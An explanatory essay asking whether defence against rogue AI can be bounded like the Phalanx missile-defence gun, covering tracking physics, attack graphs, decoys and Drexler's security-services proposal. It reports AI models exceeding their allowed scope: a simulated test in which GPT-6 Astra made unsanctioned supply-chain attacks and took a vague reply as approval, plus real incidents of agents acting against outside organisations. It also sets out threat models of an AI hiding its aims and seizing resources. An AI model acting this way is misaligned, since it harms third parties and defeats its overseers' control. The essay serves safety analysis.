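# Why missile defence is easier to bound than defence against rogue AI

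## What a bounded defence is, and why missile interceptors are the example

Missile defence means detecting missiles in flight and destroying them before they arrive. Very little time remains once a missile is near its target, and since 1980 the U.S. Navy has had a gun that can handle the last few seconds by itself, from the first radar contact to the end of firing. People who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, face a similar problem. An AI system that has escaped human control might act faster than people can respond, so part of the response would have to be automatic. Relying on a second powerful AI that is free to act as it chooses is unattractive, and some writers hope instead for automatic defenders that, like the ship's gun, each have one narrow job.

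The gun, called Phalanx, fires 20-millimetre rounds from a mounting that carries its own radars. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a reference page on naval weapons, the navies of 22 countries had about 900 of them by 2007. The U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021) says that Phalanx searches for anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft, evaluates and tracks them, opens fire, and then assesses whether it has destroyed them. It is the innermost layer of the fleet's defences and engages whatever has come through the others.

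An automated weapon's engagement envelope is the region of space, speed, time and target type inside which it may act. For Phalanx the space is small. NavWeaps gives a maximum effective range of 1,490 metres. In automatic control, the 1988 version ranks the first six threats it sees at about 9,100 metres and engages them at about 3,600. (A missile keeps closing while the gun fires, which may be why the engagement distance exceeds the effective range.)

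Public descriptions give the target's speed and heading in words rather than numbers. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists incoming anti-ship missiles and high-speed, low-level aircraft as targets, so a target has to be fast and to have got past the outer defences. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* puts the faster missiles at half a mile to a mile per second, so they cover the 9,100 metres to the ship in roughly six to eleven seconds.

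The crew decides when the Phalanx gun may fire by switching its automatic mode on or off, and on later versions a single sailor may sit at the monitoring station. Sea Sparrow, a ship-defence missile that NATO navies share, divides the work similarly. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes Sea Sparrow's fire control as automatic and "manned only to intervene".

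### Bounded and effective

A defence is bounded when its designers and operators fix four things before they switch it on: which targets it may attack, where, when, and by what means. The engagement envelope covers the first three. For Phalanx, the means are one gun and a magazine of 1,550 rounds. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles, so the magazine lasts about twenty seconds, and then at least two people have to change the ammunition cassettes.

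Only some of these limits depend on software. A software fault could make the gun pick the wrong target, but it could not make the gun leave the ship, extend its range or do anything except shoot, and the crew could still turn it off. However, rounds that miss can land well outside the area the gun protects, because at 45 degrees of elevation they carry about 5,500 metres, more than three times the effective range. When the U.S. Army adapted Phalanx to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds over its bases, it switched to self-destructing explosive rounds to lower the risk to civilians and friendly troops.

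Effectiveness is a separate matter. An effective defence stops the attack, and a defence can have either quality without the other.

The Army's version combines both. According to NavWeaps, the first two systems reached Iraq in May 2005 and reportedly shot down incoming mortar rounds, though it gives no success rate. The gun's job there was as narrow as at sea. The network around it had a broader job, because it could also send a drone with laser-guided munitions to kill whoever had fired, a person somewhere on the ground.

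A bounded defence can stay within its limits and still fail. In 1987 two Exocet missiles hit the frigate USS Stark, and 37 sailors died. According to Military Machine's *Phalanx CIWS last line defense*, the ship's Phalanx gun was in working order, but the crew had not activated it. Military Machine adds that the Navy then required automatic mode in combat zones. This loosened the limit on time to make the gun more effective, but it also meant more hours in which the gun could fire at the wrong thing.

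The examples of a defence that would be effective without being bounded are hypothetical. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) describes a scenario that he says is common in AI safety discussions, in which an extremely powerful AI agent, loyal to human values, takes control of the world and runs it. If that worked, it would also stop rogue AI, but nobody would have fixed its targets, places, times or means. Drexler rejects the scenario because he thinks that people could not agree on the values or trust the system, and that powerful actors would move to stop it before it took control.

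A defence can also lack both limits and any assurance that it will hit the right target. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) worried about someone releasing a capable hacking system that learns as it goes and wrecks computer infrastructure worldwide, whether or not the damage serves the people who released it. He did not have a defender in mind, but a government that released such a system against a hostile AI would have this kind of defence.

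### Rogue AI, services and agents

A rogue AI here means an AI system acting outside human control in ways that its developers and users did not intend. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two ways this might happen. In the first, a system escapes the laboratory during development or soon after and attacks through weaknesses in existing infrastructure or weapons. In the second, which the essay traces to an earlier scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, developers deploy a system that performs well. It becomes part of the economy and perhaps government, hides its aims, gathers factories and other resources, and attacks late. The first resembles a missile attack at least in being an attack from the start, while the second has no launch for a radar to detect.

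Two more terms concern the defender. An AI service is an AI system that performs a defined task and has no continuing goals of its own. An agent pursues a goal over time and chooses its own steps. Drexler, who did most to popularise the idea of AI services, draws the line less sharply. In his talk, services do what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources", and he would call a system an agent if it is best thought of as something that plans, interacts with the world and is directed toward goals. By that test, a self-driving car is both a service and an agent. His clearest example of a service that is not an agent is machine translation, which takes in text and produces text however much the system knows about chemistry or human motives.

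The blog Bayesian Investor notes that some narrow software needs memory, which makes it hard to say whether its goal is still narrow. The blog also quotes Drexler's concession that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

So the claim to test is about general agents, which can pursue open-ended goals across many kinds of task. Phalanx arguably counts as a tiny agent on Drexler's test, since it tracks a target and acts to destroy it. Hardly anyone worries about its agency, because its goal is complete once the missile is destroyed.

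### Drexler's prepared world

Section 32 of Drexler's 2019 report is titled "Unaligned superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability". An unaligned agent has goals that conflict with what people want, and a superintelligent one outperforms people at more or less everything. Drexler argues that if AI services become very capable before anyone builds a dangerous agent, people can use those services to prepare defences while nothing opposes them. Many writers instead assume that an unaligned superintelligent agent could amass power and dominate the world.

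Drexler borrows a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls an ability a "superpower" only when one agent far exceeds everyone else at it. An agent that emerges in a world already full of comparable systems may be enormously capable and still have no superpower. Drexler also mentions in passing that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security.

He gives four steps:

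1. Before the threat exists, highly capable systems compete as attackers and defenders in a design exercise. The simulations tilt in the attacker's favour on quality and can give the defender as large an advantage in quantity as it needs.
2. People deploy the security services that come out of this exercise ahead of time, with more physical and computing resources than they should require.
3. "Physically-oriented surveillance" then collects enough information to put a reliable upper limit on the physical capabilities of any actor who might be untrustworthy.
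4. "Physically-oriented security measures" apply ample resources to forestall whatever threats remain possible.

The phrase "physically-oriented" in the last two steps narrows Drexler's proposal considerably. His summary of the section concerns agents that dominate the world "by physical means". He addresses hacking only in the remark about secure operating systems, and none of the four steps is aimed specifically at an AI that works by persuading people. His proposal is therefore strongest against attackers that need matter and energy, which are also the easiest to compare with missiles.

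Drexler's proposal also differs from an interceptor such as Phalanx in that it sets a bound on the attacker, not the defender. Its third step works out the most that an attacker could physically do. None of the four steps fixes the defender's own targets, places or times, and Drexler describes both surveillance and security measures as "ongoing". He does want the services to be impartial and genuinely defensive, and in his talk he said that security systems could someday be "both benign and effective". But a defence can be benign without being bounded, just as a police force with unlimited jurisdiction might behave very well. Drexler also allows that crude security measures could require strong interventions, or tight restrictions on what physical resources anyone may hold, while better designs could presumably make do with milder ones.

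Drexler calls his design an abstract sketch, and he leaves open who would set the policies of the security services and why powerful states would agree to them. But he claims that it does not require first solving the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI agent want what people want. On his account, AI systems can help people design and run security policies without any single agent pursuing a goal of its own.

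In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, after large language models (systems trained on vast amounts of text, such as GPT-4) had changed the field. The review skips sections 26 to 37, so he neither revised nor withdrew section 32, but several changes elsewhere are still relevant to it.

Drexler had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models turned out to be one general technology that developers adapt to translation, coding or medical questions through further training and instructions. He sees this as good news for services, since general ability makes systems easier to specialise. The news is mixed for a bounded defender, because Phalanx can only shoot, whereas a defender built on a general model may be able to do many other things, and only its training, its instructions and the access people give it keep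 it to its task. Drexler calls the resulting focus "flawed, but bounded".

The other change affects the timetable. Drexler wrote in 2023 that general agents may be more directly accessible than he had thought and that people will probably build them, though he still saw little need for them. He called one lesson of language models "far from reassuring", because a model with no goals of its own can readily play an agent with dangerous ones. Section 32 relies on a period when strong services exist but strong hostile agents do not. If both arrive together, the defenders lose much of their head start. Drexler also expected the main threat to come from misaligned humans, through malice, irresponsibility or hunger for power.

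### The argument in premises

Drexler never compares his security services with missile interceptors. He comes nearest when he lists "defensive weapon systems" alongside police and arms control among the services that keep order today, and he does not develop the point. Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay Keep The Future Human expresses the same broad hope. Aguirre argues that "Tool AI", which stays under human control, can deliver almost everything people want from AI without costing a country its security, and he sorts systems by how autonomous, general and capable they are. The Navy, NavWeaps and the other sources on Phalanx supply facts about a gun, and AI safety does not come into them. Joined together, the two bodies of writing suggest an argument of this form:

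1. Missile interceptors are safe to automate because their task is narrow.
2. Engineers could make the defence against rogue AI equally narrow, and it would still work.
3. So defence against rogue AI needs no general agent.

The first premise is close enough to true. The crew that switches the system on arguably deserves some of the credit, but its job is manageable for the same reason, since it amounts to judging whether missiles are likely that day. The dispute is over the second premise. The argument depends mostly on that premise's last clause, because anyone can build a narrow defender that attackers can get around. Some critics also doubt that a collection of services could react as quickly as a single agent.

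Whether the second premise holds depends on the attack as much as on the engineers. Phalanx's designers could fix its limits in advance because missile attacks have five convenient properties:

- A missile's motion is predictable over the few seconds that matter, so a gun with a short, fixed reach can be in the right place.
- There are few kinds of target, and engineers can list them beforehand.
- The attack is short. A crew can leave the gun on for a dangerous passage and off for the rest of the voyage, and twenty seconds of ammunition is a sensible amount to carry.
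- Missiles adapt slowly. Phalanx's main versions entered service in 1980, 1988 and 1999, and between upgrades the old limits stayed roughly right.
- The attack takes place in a single domain, the air around the ship, and one kind of weapon can meet it there.

The first, second, third and fifth properties each support one of the four limits: place, targets, time and means. Slow adaptation supports all four, because a limit that was right last year is of little use against an attacker that has since studied it. Where an AI attack lacks one of these properties, engineers have to loosen the matching limit or accept that some attacks will fall outside it.

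## Knowing in advance where the threat can go

A missile's position a few seconds from now depends almost entirely on its present position and speed. A gun's computer has to work out both from radar readings, each of which might be ten metres off. A line joining the readings would zigzag in a way that no missile could fly, and a gun that aimed along it would miss.

### From radar readings to a predicted path

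Tracking systems get round this by repeating a cycle. They measure the target, predict where it will be at the next reading, and correct the prediction when that reading arrives. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. For one quantity, such as distance, the correction takes a single line:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

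P is the variance of the prediction, meaning the square of its typical error, and R is the variance of the measurement. K therefore lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves toward the new reading. Suppose the predicted distance to a rocket is 5,000 metres, give or take 20, and the radar measures 5,030, give or take 10. K is then 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8, and the new estimate is 5,024 metres. Its typical error is about 9 metres, less than that of either the prediction or the radar reading. If the target might turn, engineers set P higher, so the estimate follows the radar more closely, including its noise.

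The full filter estimates position and velocity together, and velocity takes longer to estimate accurately. Two readings taken one second apart, each with a ten-metre error, give the speed only to within about 14 metres per second. Readings taken ten seconds apart give it to within about 1.4 metres per second. The track therefore improves during the flight, but the defence has less time left to use it.

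Once an unguided rocket's motor has burned out, only gravity and air resistance act on it, so the rest of its path can be calculated. Without air resistance, a rocket launched at speed v and an angle of 45 degrees would land v²/g away, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 300 metres per second, it would land about 9.2 kilometres away after about 43 seconds.

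Because the range depends on the square of the speed, a 1% error in speed (3 metres per second) moves the predicted impact by 2%, or about 180 metres. The rocket climbs at 45 degrees, the angle of greatest range, so a one-degree error in that angle moves the predicted impact by only about six metres. A one-degree error in compass direction moves it about 160 metres to one side. Air resistance makes real rockets fall well short of these distances, so the defence has to include drag in its prediction, which adds some error.

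Predicting a rocket's landing point to within a couple of hundred metres can show whether it will hit a town or the fields around it. Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down short-range rockets, uses predictions of this kind to ignore rockets bound for open ground, which saves interceptors. In *Golden Dome*, an assessment of a U.S. plan for a nationwide missile shield, Lamb and Grego (2025) report a claim that Iron Dome disables about 80–90% of the simple rockets "it engages", a figure that excludes the rockets it ignores.

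The same physics applies to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). According to *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by an American Physical Society panel, an ICBM would take about 40 minutes to fly the 11,000 kilometres from North Korea to Boston. Its engines burn for the first three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, with no air to disturb it, and its final descent through the atmosphere takes less than a minute.

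A coasting warhead is one of the easiest moving objects to predict. Yet after the United States had spent some $400 billion, the study group concluded that nobody has shown any system so far to be effective against realistic ICBM threats. One reason is that, in a vacuum, a decoy beside the warhead follows an equally predictable path.

### Targets that can steer

A guided missile can turn, so predicting a single path isn't enough. The defence needs the missile's reachable set, which is every state an attacker's limits allow it to reach within a given time. For a missile, that mostly means every point where it could be t seconds from now.

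Start from the point that the missile would reach if it flew straight on, and let a be the hardest acceleration that it can manage in any direction. A push at time s has t − s seconds left in which to carry the missile off its line, so the total displacement is the sum of all the pushes, each multiplied by its remaining time. That sum is largest if the missile pushes as hard as it can in one direction throughout. Adding up a × (t − s) from s = 0 to s = t then gives

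r = ½at²

However the missile manoeuvres, it stays within a ball of radius r around the point it would reach if it flew straight on. Engineers usually state the acceleration a in multiples of g. The table compares a sluggish target capable of 0.5 g with an agile missile capable of 10 g.

| Time since the last reading | Greatest displacement at 0.5 g | Greatest displacement at 10 g |
|---|---|---|
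| 1 second | 2.5 m | 49 m |
| 2 seconds | 10 m | 196 m |
| 5 seconds | 61 m | 1,226 m |

The round's flight time matters more than the missile's agility because the formula squares the time, so it is better to fire when the missile is close. If a round takes a second and a half to arrive, a 10 g missile could be 110 metres from where the gun aimed, and the round cannot change course. If it takes half a second, the missile could be 12 metres away, and a burst of several dozen rounds has some chance of hitting it.

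The bound also overstates how far an attacking missile can stray, because the missile still has to hit the ship. A missile flying at 300 metres per second that turned at 10 g for five seconds would swing through just over 90 degrees and no longer be heading for the ship. If it starts out pointing at the ship and has to hit it five seconds later, it can swerve but must then turn back, so it can get at most about 210 metres from its original line. This helps a gun on the ship under attack, since the missile has to come to it, much more than a gun defending a ship some distance away.

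An interceptor missile can steer, unlike a bullet, but it has to turn harder than its target because it reacts after the target moves. Suppose it needs half a second to notice a turn and respond. If the target turns two seconds before interception, the interceptor has one and a half seconds to match the shift, so it needs about 1.8 times the target's acceleration. If the target turns one second before, the interceptor needs four times the target's acceleration. It cannot respond at all to a turn made in the last half second.

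The steering rule can also raise the acceleration an interceptor needs. Under proportional navigation, a common rule, the interceptor turns in proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target rotates. At a typical setting, if the target holds a steady turn, the interceptor must reach three times the target's acceleration by the time they meet, even if the interceptor responds instantly.

The formula r = ½at² gives much wider bounds for cruise missiles and hypersonic glide vehicles, because they can keep turning for minutes. A cruise missile has an engine and wings and steers all the way. A hypersonic glide vehicle rides up on a rocket, separates, and glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. A glider that could turn at 2 g might be 35 kilometres to one side after a minute. After ten minutes the formula gives about 3,500 kilometres, but a glider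 moving at 3 kilometres per second could fly only 1,800 kilometres in that time, so its speed sets the tighter limit. A cruise missile moving at 250 metres per second could be anywhere within 150 kilometres of its starting point after ten minutes.

Those limits are still known in advance, but a circle 1,800 kilometres in radius can hold most of a continent's cities, and a defender cannot tell until late which of them to protect. The American Physical Society's group did not study manoeuvring and glider-like warheads, or the larger Russian and Chinese forces that may use them. It judged that defending against these would probably be much harder than defending against the simple North Korean missiles it did study, a task it already found extremely challenging.

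The bound also depends on intelligence, because the defence has to estimate a. If the enemy's missile can pull 20 g and the defence assumed 10, the true radius is twice the calculated one. Modifications made during a war can cause such errors. They are serious, but the error in the radius is proportional to the error in a, and physical limits such as the strength of the airframe and the thickness of the air keep any missile's a from rising very far.

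### The same arithmetic applied to the defender

Much of an automatic weapon's safety comes from applying these calculations to the weapon itself. A no-fire sector is a range of directions in which a gun may not shoot, usually because the ship's mast or another vessel is in the way. A mount that turns through 360 degrees and elevates through 100 has 36,000 positions at one-degree steps, and engineers can check them all against the layout before the ship leaves harbour. One degree is about 96 metres wide at 5,500 metres, roughly as far as Phalanx rounds carry, so a margin of that width covers the gaps between checked positions.

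Other ships move, but the positions they can reach are limited too. A ship doing 30 knots covers about 300 metres in the twenty seconds a Phalanx takes to empty its magazine, and the crew can widen the sector to allow for that.

Engineers can also work out the worst case for falling rounds and debris without predicting each flight in detail. Without air resistance, a round fired at 1,000 metres per second could travel about 100 kilometres. Drag shortens the flight, so this is a safe upper limit, although a small shell would really land within a few kilometres. Similarly, if a missile breaks up at a height of 1,000 metres while flying at 300 metres per second, a fragment that keeps that speed can land at most about 10 kilometres away, whichever direction it takes. If the blast adds another 100 metres per second, the limit grows to about 17 kilometres. Commanders can decide months ahead whether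 to accept that risk over a city.

These calculations can also show in advance that a defence will not work. To destroy an ICBM while its engines are still burning, an interceptor has to reach it within minutes of launch. Lamb and Grego estimate that the likely interception points for North Korean missiles are more than 500 kilometres from any practical base, and that an interceptor would have roughly 100 to 200 seconds to reach them. It would have to average between 2.5 and 5 kilometres per second from a standing start.

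Basing interceptors in orbit shortens the distance they must travel, but most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. The number needed can be estimated without building or testing the system. Lamb and Grego cite an estimate of at least 1,600 to meet four liquid-fuelled missiles launched together, assuming the system fires automatically without verifying the threat. For ten solid-fuelled missiles, which burn out faster, the estimate is about 40,000.

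### What an intruder on a network can reach

Physical distance matters little for an AI attacking through computers. Its position at any moment is the set of machines, accounts and permissions it controls, and its reachable set is everything it could come to control from there.

Security engineers map where an intruder could go with an attack graph. Each node is something the intruder could hold, such as access to a laptop or an administrator's account, and each edge is a step from one node to another. Suppose a small company has a receptionist's laptop, a file server, a backup server and a research database. The receptionist's password works on the file server, so there is an edge from the laptop to the file server. The file server can connect to the backup server, which runs old software with a known flaw, so there is an edge between those two as well. No known step leads to the database.

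To find the reachable set, a program starts with the laptop, adds every machine reachable in one step from those already in the set, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. Here the set contains the laptop, the file server and the backup server. If the company repairs the backup server, the set shrinks to the laptop and the file server.

The number of possible routes makes little difference to this calculation. In a network of ten machines where each can connect to all the others, 109,601 routes lead from one given machine to another without visiting any machine twice, yet the reachable set still has only ten members. A missile has infinitely many possible paths, and the ball around its straight-on position contains them all. Both attackers have endless paths, so defence depends on whether the defender knows an outer limit on them beforehand.

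Unlike the missile formula, which gives an upper limit on where a missile can be, an attack graph gives only a lower limit on what an intruder can reach. Engineers can draw only the edges they know about, so the graph leaves out any path that depends on an undiscovered flaw. Suppose the file server has an unnoticed fault that opens a way to the research database. An intruder can then reach the database, but the program does not count it as reachable.

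Errors also have more predictable effects in missile defence. If a missile can accelerate twice as hard as the defender estimated, the radius of the region it can reach is twice the estimate. When a defender against rogue AI misses one connection in a network graph, the omission may have no effect, or the missed connection may join a group of ten machines to a network of ten thousand. The defender can't tell which from the graph.

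An engineer can use the graph to set an upper limit on where the threat can go by assuming that every machine has an undiscovered flaw and counting every connection as an edge. This limit is reliable but useless for most organisations, because it includes everything attached to the network and often the internet as well. To narrow it, the engineer has to assume that some component works as intended, such as a firewall between two parts of the network, and the limit is then only as reliable as that component. For some small programs, a mathematical proof can justify this assumption by showing that certain edges cannot exist.

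Some researchers count the fewest zero-days, meaning flaws the defenders do not yet know about, that an intruder would need to reach a given machine. This measure is called k-zero-day safety. If the number is three, a human attacker might give up, since finding even one can take skilled people a long time. But the measure reflects the effort an attack requires, and that effort falls if a machine can do the searching.

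### How well AI systems find missing edges

Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems appears to have quickly become easier in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

That is the developer's own account, but outside testers report something similar. Irregular, a security company, gives AI models objectives against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw or predefined route. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on the tasks it rated easy rose from 14% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 63% for Astra, and success on medium tasks rose from 15% to 30%. If a route needed three independent steps, each as hard as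 an easy task, the chance of getting through would have risen from about 0.3% to 25%. Real steps are rarely independent, so these figures are only a rough guide to how fast a margin of "three unknown flaws" can shrink.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a test that comes close to checking an attack graph directly. With help from the security company SpecterOps, it built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and deliberately planted no way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security design. The models started with a connection to the network but no password, and their goal was to gain administrative control of the research division's machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed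 run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying that the models found attack paths "that we did not intentionally place". One of the edges missing from the map existed because AISI had misconfigured the network's router, which let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. This makes the result a weaker measure of how well the models attack a hardened network. But it is good evidence that maps can be incomplete, because specialists had designed the network, other specialists had reviewed it, and it still contained an edge that none of them had intended.

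The test had other limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and some Windows protections were off for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result should not be taken as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own.

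Switching off the safeguards is fairly realistic. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and people who run such models themselves can often remove the safeguards.

### Leaving the map altogether

An intruder can also go somewhere the defender never mapped. In September 2026 AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which tested how often AI models do this without being asked. The test used 100 scenarios written by a language model, each run five times. Every scenario gave the model under test a hacking exercise with a named target and a list of the parts of the network it was allowed to attack. Most runs opened with notes on earlier attempts, all recorded as failures. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident.

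Other language models simulated the network, websites and people in the test, so Astra could not reach any outside system. The researchers also turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are separate filters that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity.

Souly and colleagues were looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target depends on. GPT-6 Astra tried to put malicious code into an outside open-source project, whose code anyone can use, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes these as completed attacks, but the figures also include attempts that the project's simulated maintainer rejected. Some runs ended before the model had finished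 trying, so the rates would probably have been higher with more time.

An attack graph of the permitted network would have left out both that maintainer and the connection to them. Engineers could have listed every flaw in every machine they owned and still missed the route, because it began with a stranger's project on the internet.

The percentages do not measure how often Astra would behave this way in ordinary use. The scenarios were designed to elicit the behaviour, and the model often commented that its surroundings might be simulated, sometimes giving that as its reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues think this explains part of the result but doubt it explains all of it, since the model also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. In one case, the model took a string of characters as fake, and so as evidence of a simulation, because it counted 63 characters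 instead of 64.

At least one case has occurred outside a simulation. AISI disclosed that during one of its routine tests, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

The test also produced evidence about written limits, which matter for defenders too. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of bounds and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most serious behaviour fell from 26 runs in 50 to 4 in 49. Without the extra sentence, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs of these scenarios. The same automated reply always told it to carry on using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval.

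One sentence therefore removed most of the problem, and better-written rules might remove more. But a rule like this only reduces how often a system goes somewhere, while a no-fire sector built into a gun's mount physically prevents the gun from firing in that direction. GPT-6 Astra was playing the attacker in these tests, but a defender built on a similar model, with its permitted targets set out in its instructions, would have the same kind of soft limit. Four runs in 49 is a high failure rate for a system that is supposed to stay inside a fixed area.

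The simulation itself was a harder limit. Astra could not reach a real system, because AISI had not connected it to any. Engineers can give a defender this kind of limit by leaving out unneeded connections, provided they check which connections exist. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during security tests. Help Net Security attributes this to a configuration mistake that had left an outside company's testing environment connected to the open internet.

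## Telling a threat from everything else

A defence can predict an object's path precisely without knowing what the object is. An airliner on a steady course is as easy to track as a rocket, but the defence must not fire at it. Engineers use the word "discrimination" for telling a real threat from decoys, friendly objects and harmless activity. A bounded defence depends on discrimination to stay within its limits, because a system permitted to fire only at missiles will still fire at an aircraft if its software misclassifies the aircraft as a missile.

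### How an air-defence system sorts its tracks

Successive radar readings of one object form a track, which gives the object's speed, height and heading. The strength of the radar echo gives a rough idea of the object's size and shape. The defence can also send a coded radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with the right code. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of an answer is much weaker evidence of a threat, since the object could be a missile, an enemy aircraft or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

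These few measurements go a long way, as some rough figures show:

| Object | Speed (metres per second) | Typical path | IFF reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | About 250 | Level at 10 to 12 km, or descending to an airport | Civilian code |
| Friendly fighter going home | 150 to 300 | Descending toward its base | Military code |
| Sea-skimming missile | 250 to 1,000 or more | A few metres above the water, toward a ship | None |
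| Anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters | Often above 600 | Down toward a radar | None |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 1,000 or more | Falling steeply from a great height | None |

Patriot is the U.S. Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. It identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). According to MIT Technology Review, it can also distinguish several kinds of missile and estimate where each will land, and the crew sees the results as icons on a screen.

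Because the list of objects is short, engineers can test the sorting fairly thoroughly. Suppose they divide speed into ten bands, height into ten, heading into twelve and echo strength into five, and record whether the object replies. That makes 12,000 combinations, which a simulator taking ten seconds on each could test in about 33 hours. Engineers know the right answer in most cases because physics limits which measurements can occur together. An airliner, for example, doesn't fall at a kilometre per second. The test also shows where two kinds of object share a combination. A real programme takes longer, since testers also have to try crowded skies, jamming and faulty equipment, but the list of objects grows only when somebody builds a new kind of weapon.

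### Decoys that fly like warheads

The sorting relies on different objects moving differently, which they don't do in space. Air resistance slows a light object much more than a heavy one of the same size. If a half-kilogram balloon and a 300-kilogram warhead had the same size, shape and speed, the air would push on both with the same force, and the balloon would slow down 600 times as quickly. Above the atmosphere there is no such force, so the balloon keeps pace with the warhead while both are coasting. Telling them apart is therefore hardest during coasting, which is also the most predictable part of the flight.

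The American Physical Society's study group describes a warhead only about a metre long travelling in a "threat cloud" of spent rocket stages, insulation and other debris. An attacker can add balloons of aluminium-coated plastic that look like a warhead to radar and infrared sensors. It can also hide the warhead inside one of many balloons, or release objects that all look different so that the warhead doesn't stand out. The study group thinks such countermeasures are probably widely available, because the physics and engineering are well established. North Korea has shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage, which could fill the cloud with fragments that look like a warhead on radar.

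The United States relies on Ground-based Midcourse Defense, a system with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, to hit warheads in space. Each interceptor releases a small vehicle that steers itself into the target. The target comes into the vehicle's view about a minute before impact and remains a point of light until the last few seconds. The plan is to fire four or five interceptors at every object that might be the warhead. At four each, 44 interceptors are enough for eleven objects, so one warhead with ten convincing balloon decoys could use them all up.

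Firing more interceptors helps only if they fail for different reasons. The system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and the study group's 2025 revision. If every shot had an independent 55% chance, at least one of four shots would hit about 96% of the time. But if the sensors mistake a decoy balloon for the warhead, all four interceptors will target the balloon.

Flight tests provide little evidence of how well the system can tell warheads from decoys. As of 2021, none had included complex countermeasures. Some included decoys, but the testers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor beforehand to use the difference. The American Physical Society's group expects a new interceptor to fix some reliability problems, but says the problem of separating warheads from decoys "will remain unsolved". The group concludes that the system may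 have some capability against a few missiles with simple countermeasures, and the Pentagon's testing office reached the same conclusion.

Decoys also make defence more expensive. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) compares what the United States would have to spend on interceptors to stop 90% of warheads with what China or Russia would spend on the missiles. If interceptors hit 90% of the time and the defence could recognise every decoy, the United States would spend about eight times as much as the attacker. If interceptors hit half the time and each warhead came with two decoys that the defence could not recognise, it would spend about 70 times as much. The decoys triple the number of objects to shoot at, so they probably account for a threefold rise, and the less accurate interceptors for the rest.

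The study group notes that lightweight decoys can't fool systems such as Iron Dome and Patriot, which work inside the atmosphere, where air separates the decoys from the warhead. With a long-range missile, this happens only in the last ten seconds or so of the warhead's flight, and an interceptor that waits that long can protect only a small area around its base.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

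In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot mistook friendly aircraft for threats even though nobody was trying to deceive it. In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. It fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

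The two countries' inquiries placed the weight differently. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command concluded that a failure in the aircraft's transponder led to the misidentification, and that the crew had followed the existing rules. The British board of inquiry also thought that the transponder had failed, most likely because it lost power without setting off a warning in the cockpit. But the board listed several other causes:

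- The criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were therefore "very broad". As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met them. The board thought that the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.
- The battery could check one encrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used.
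- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and had spent little time on recognising false alarms.

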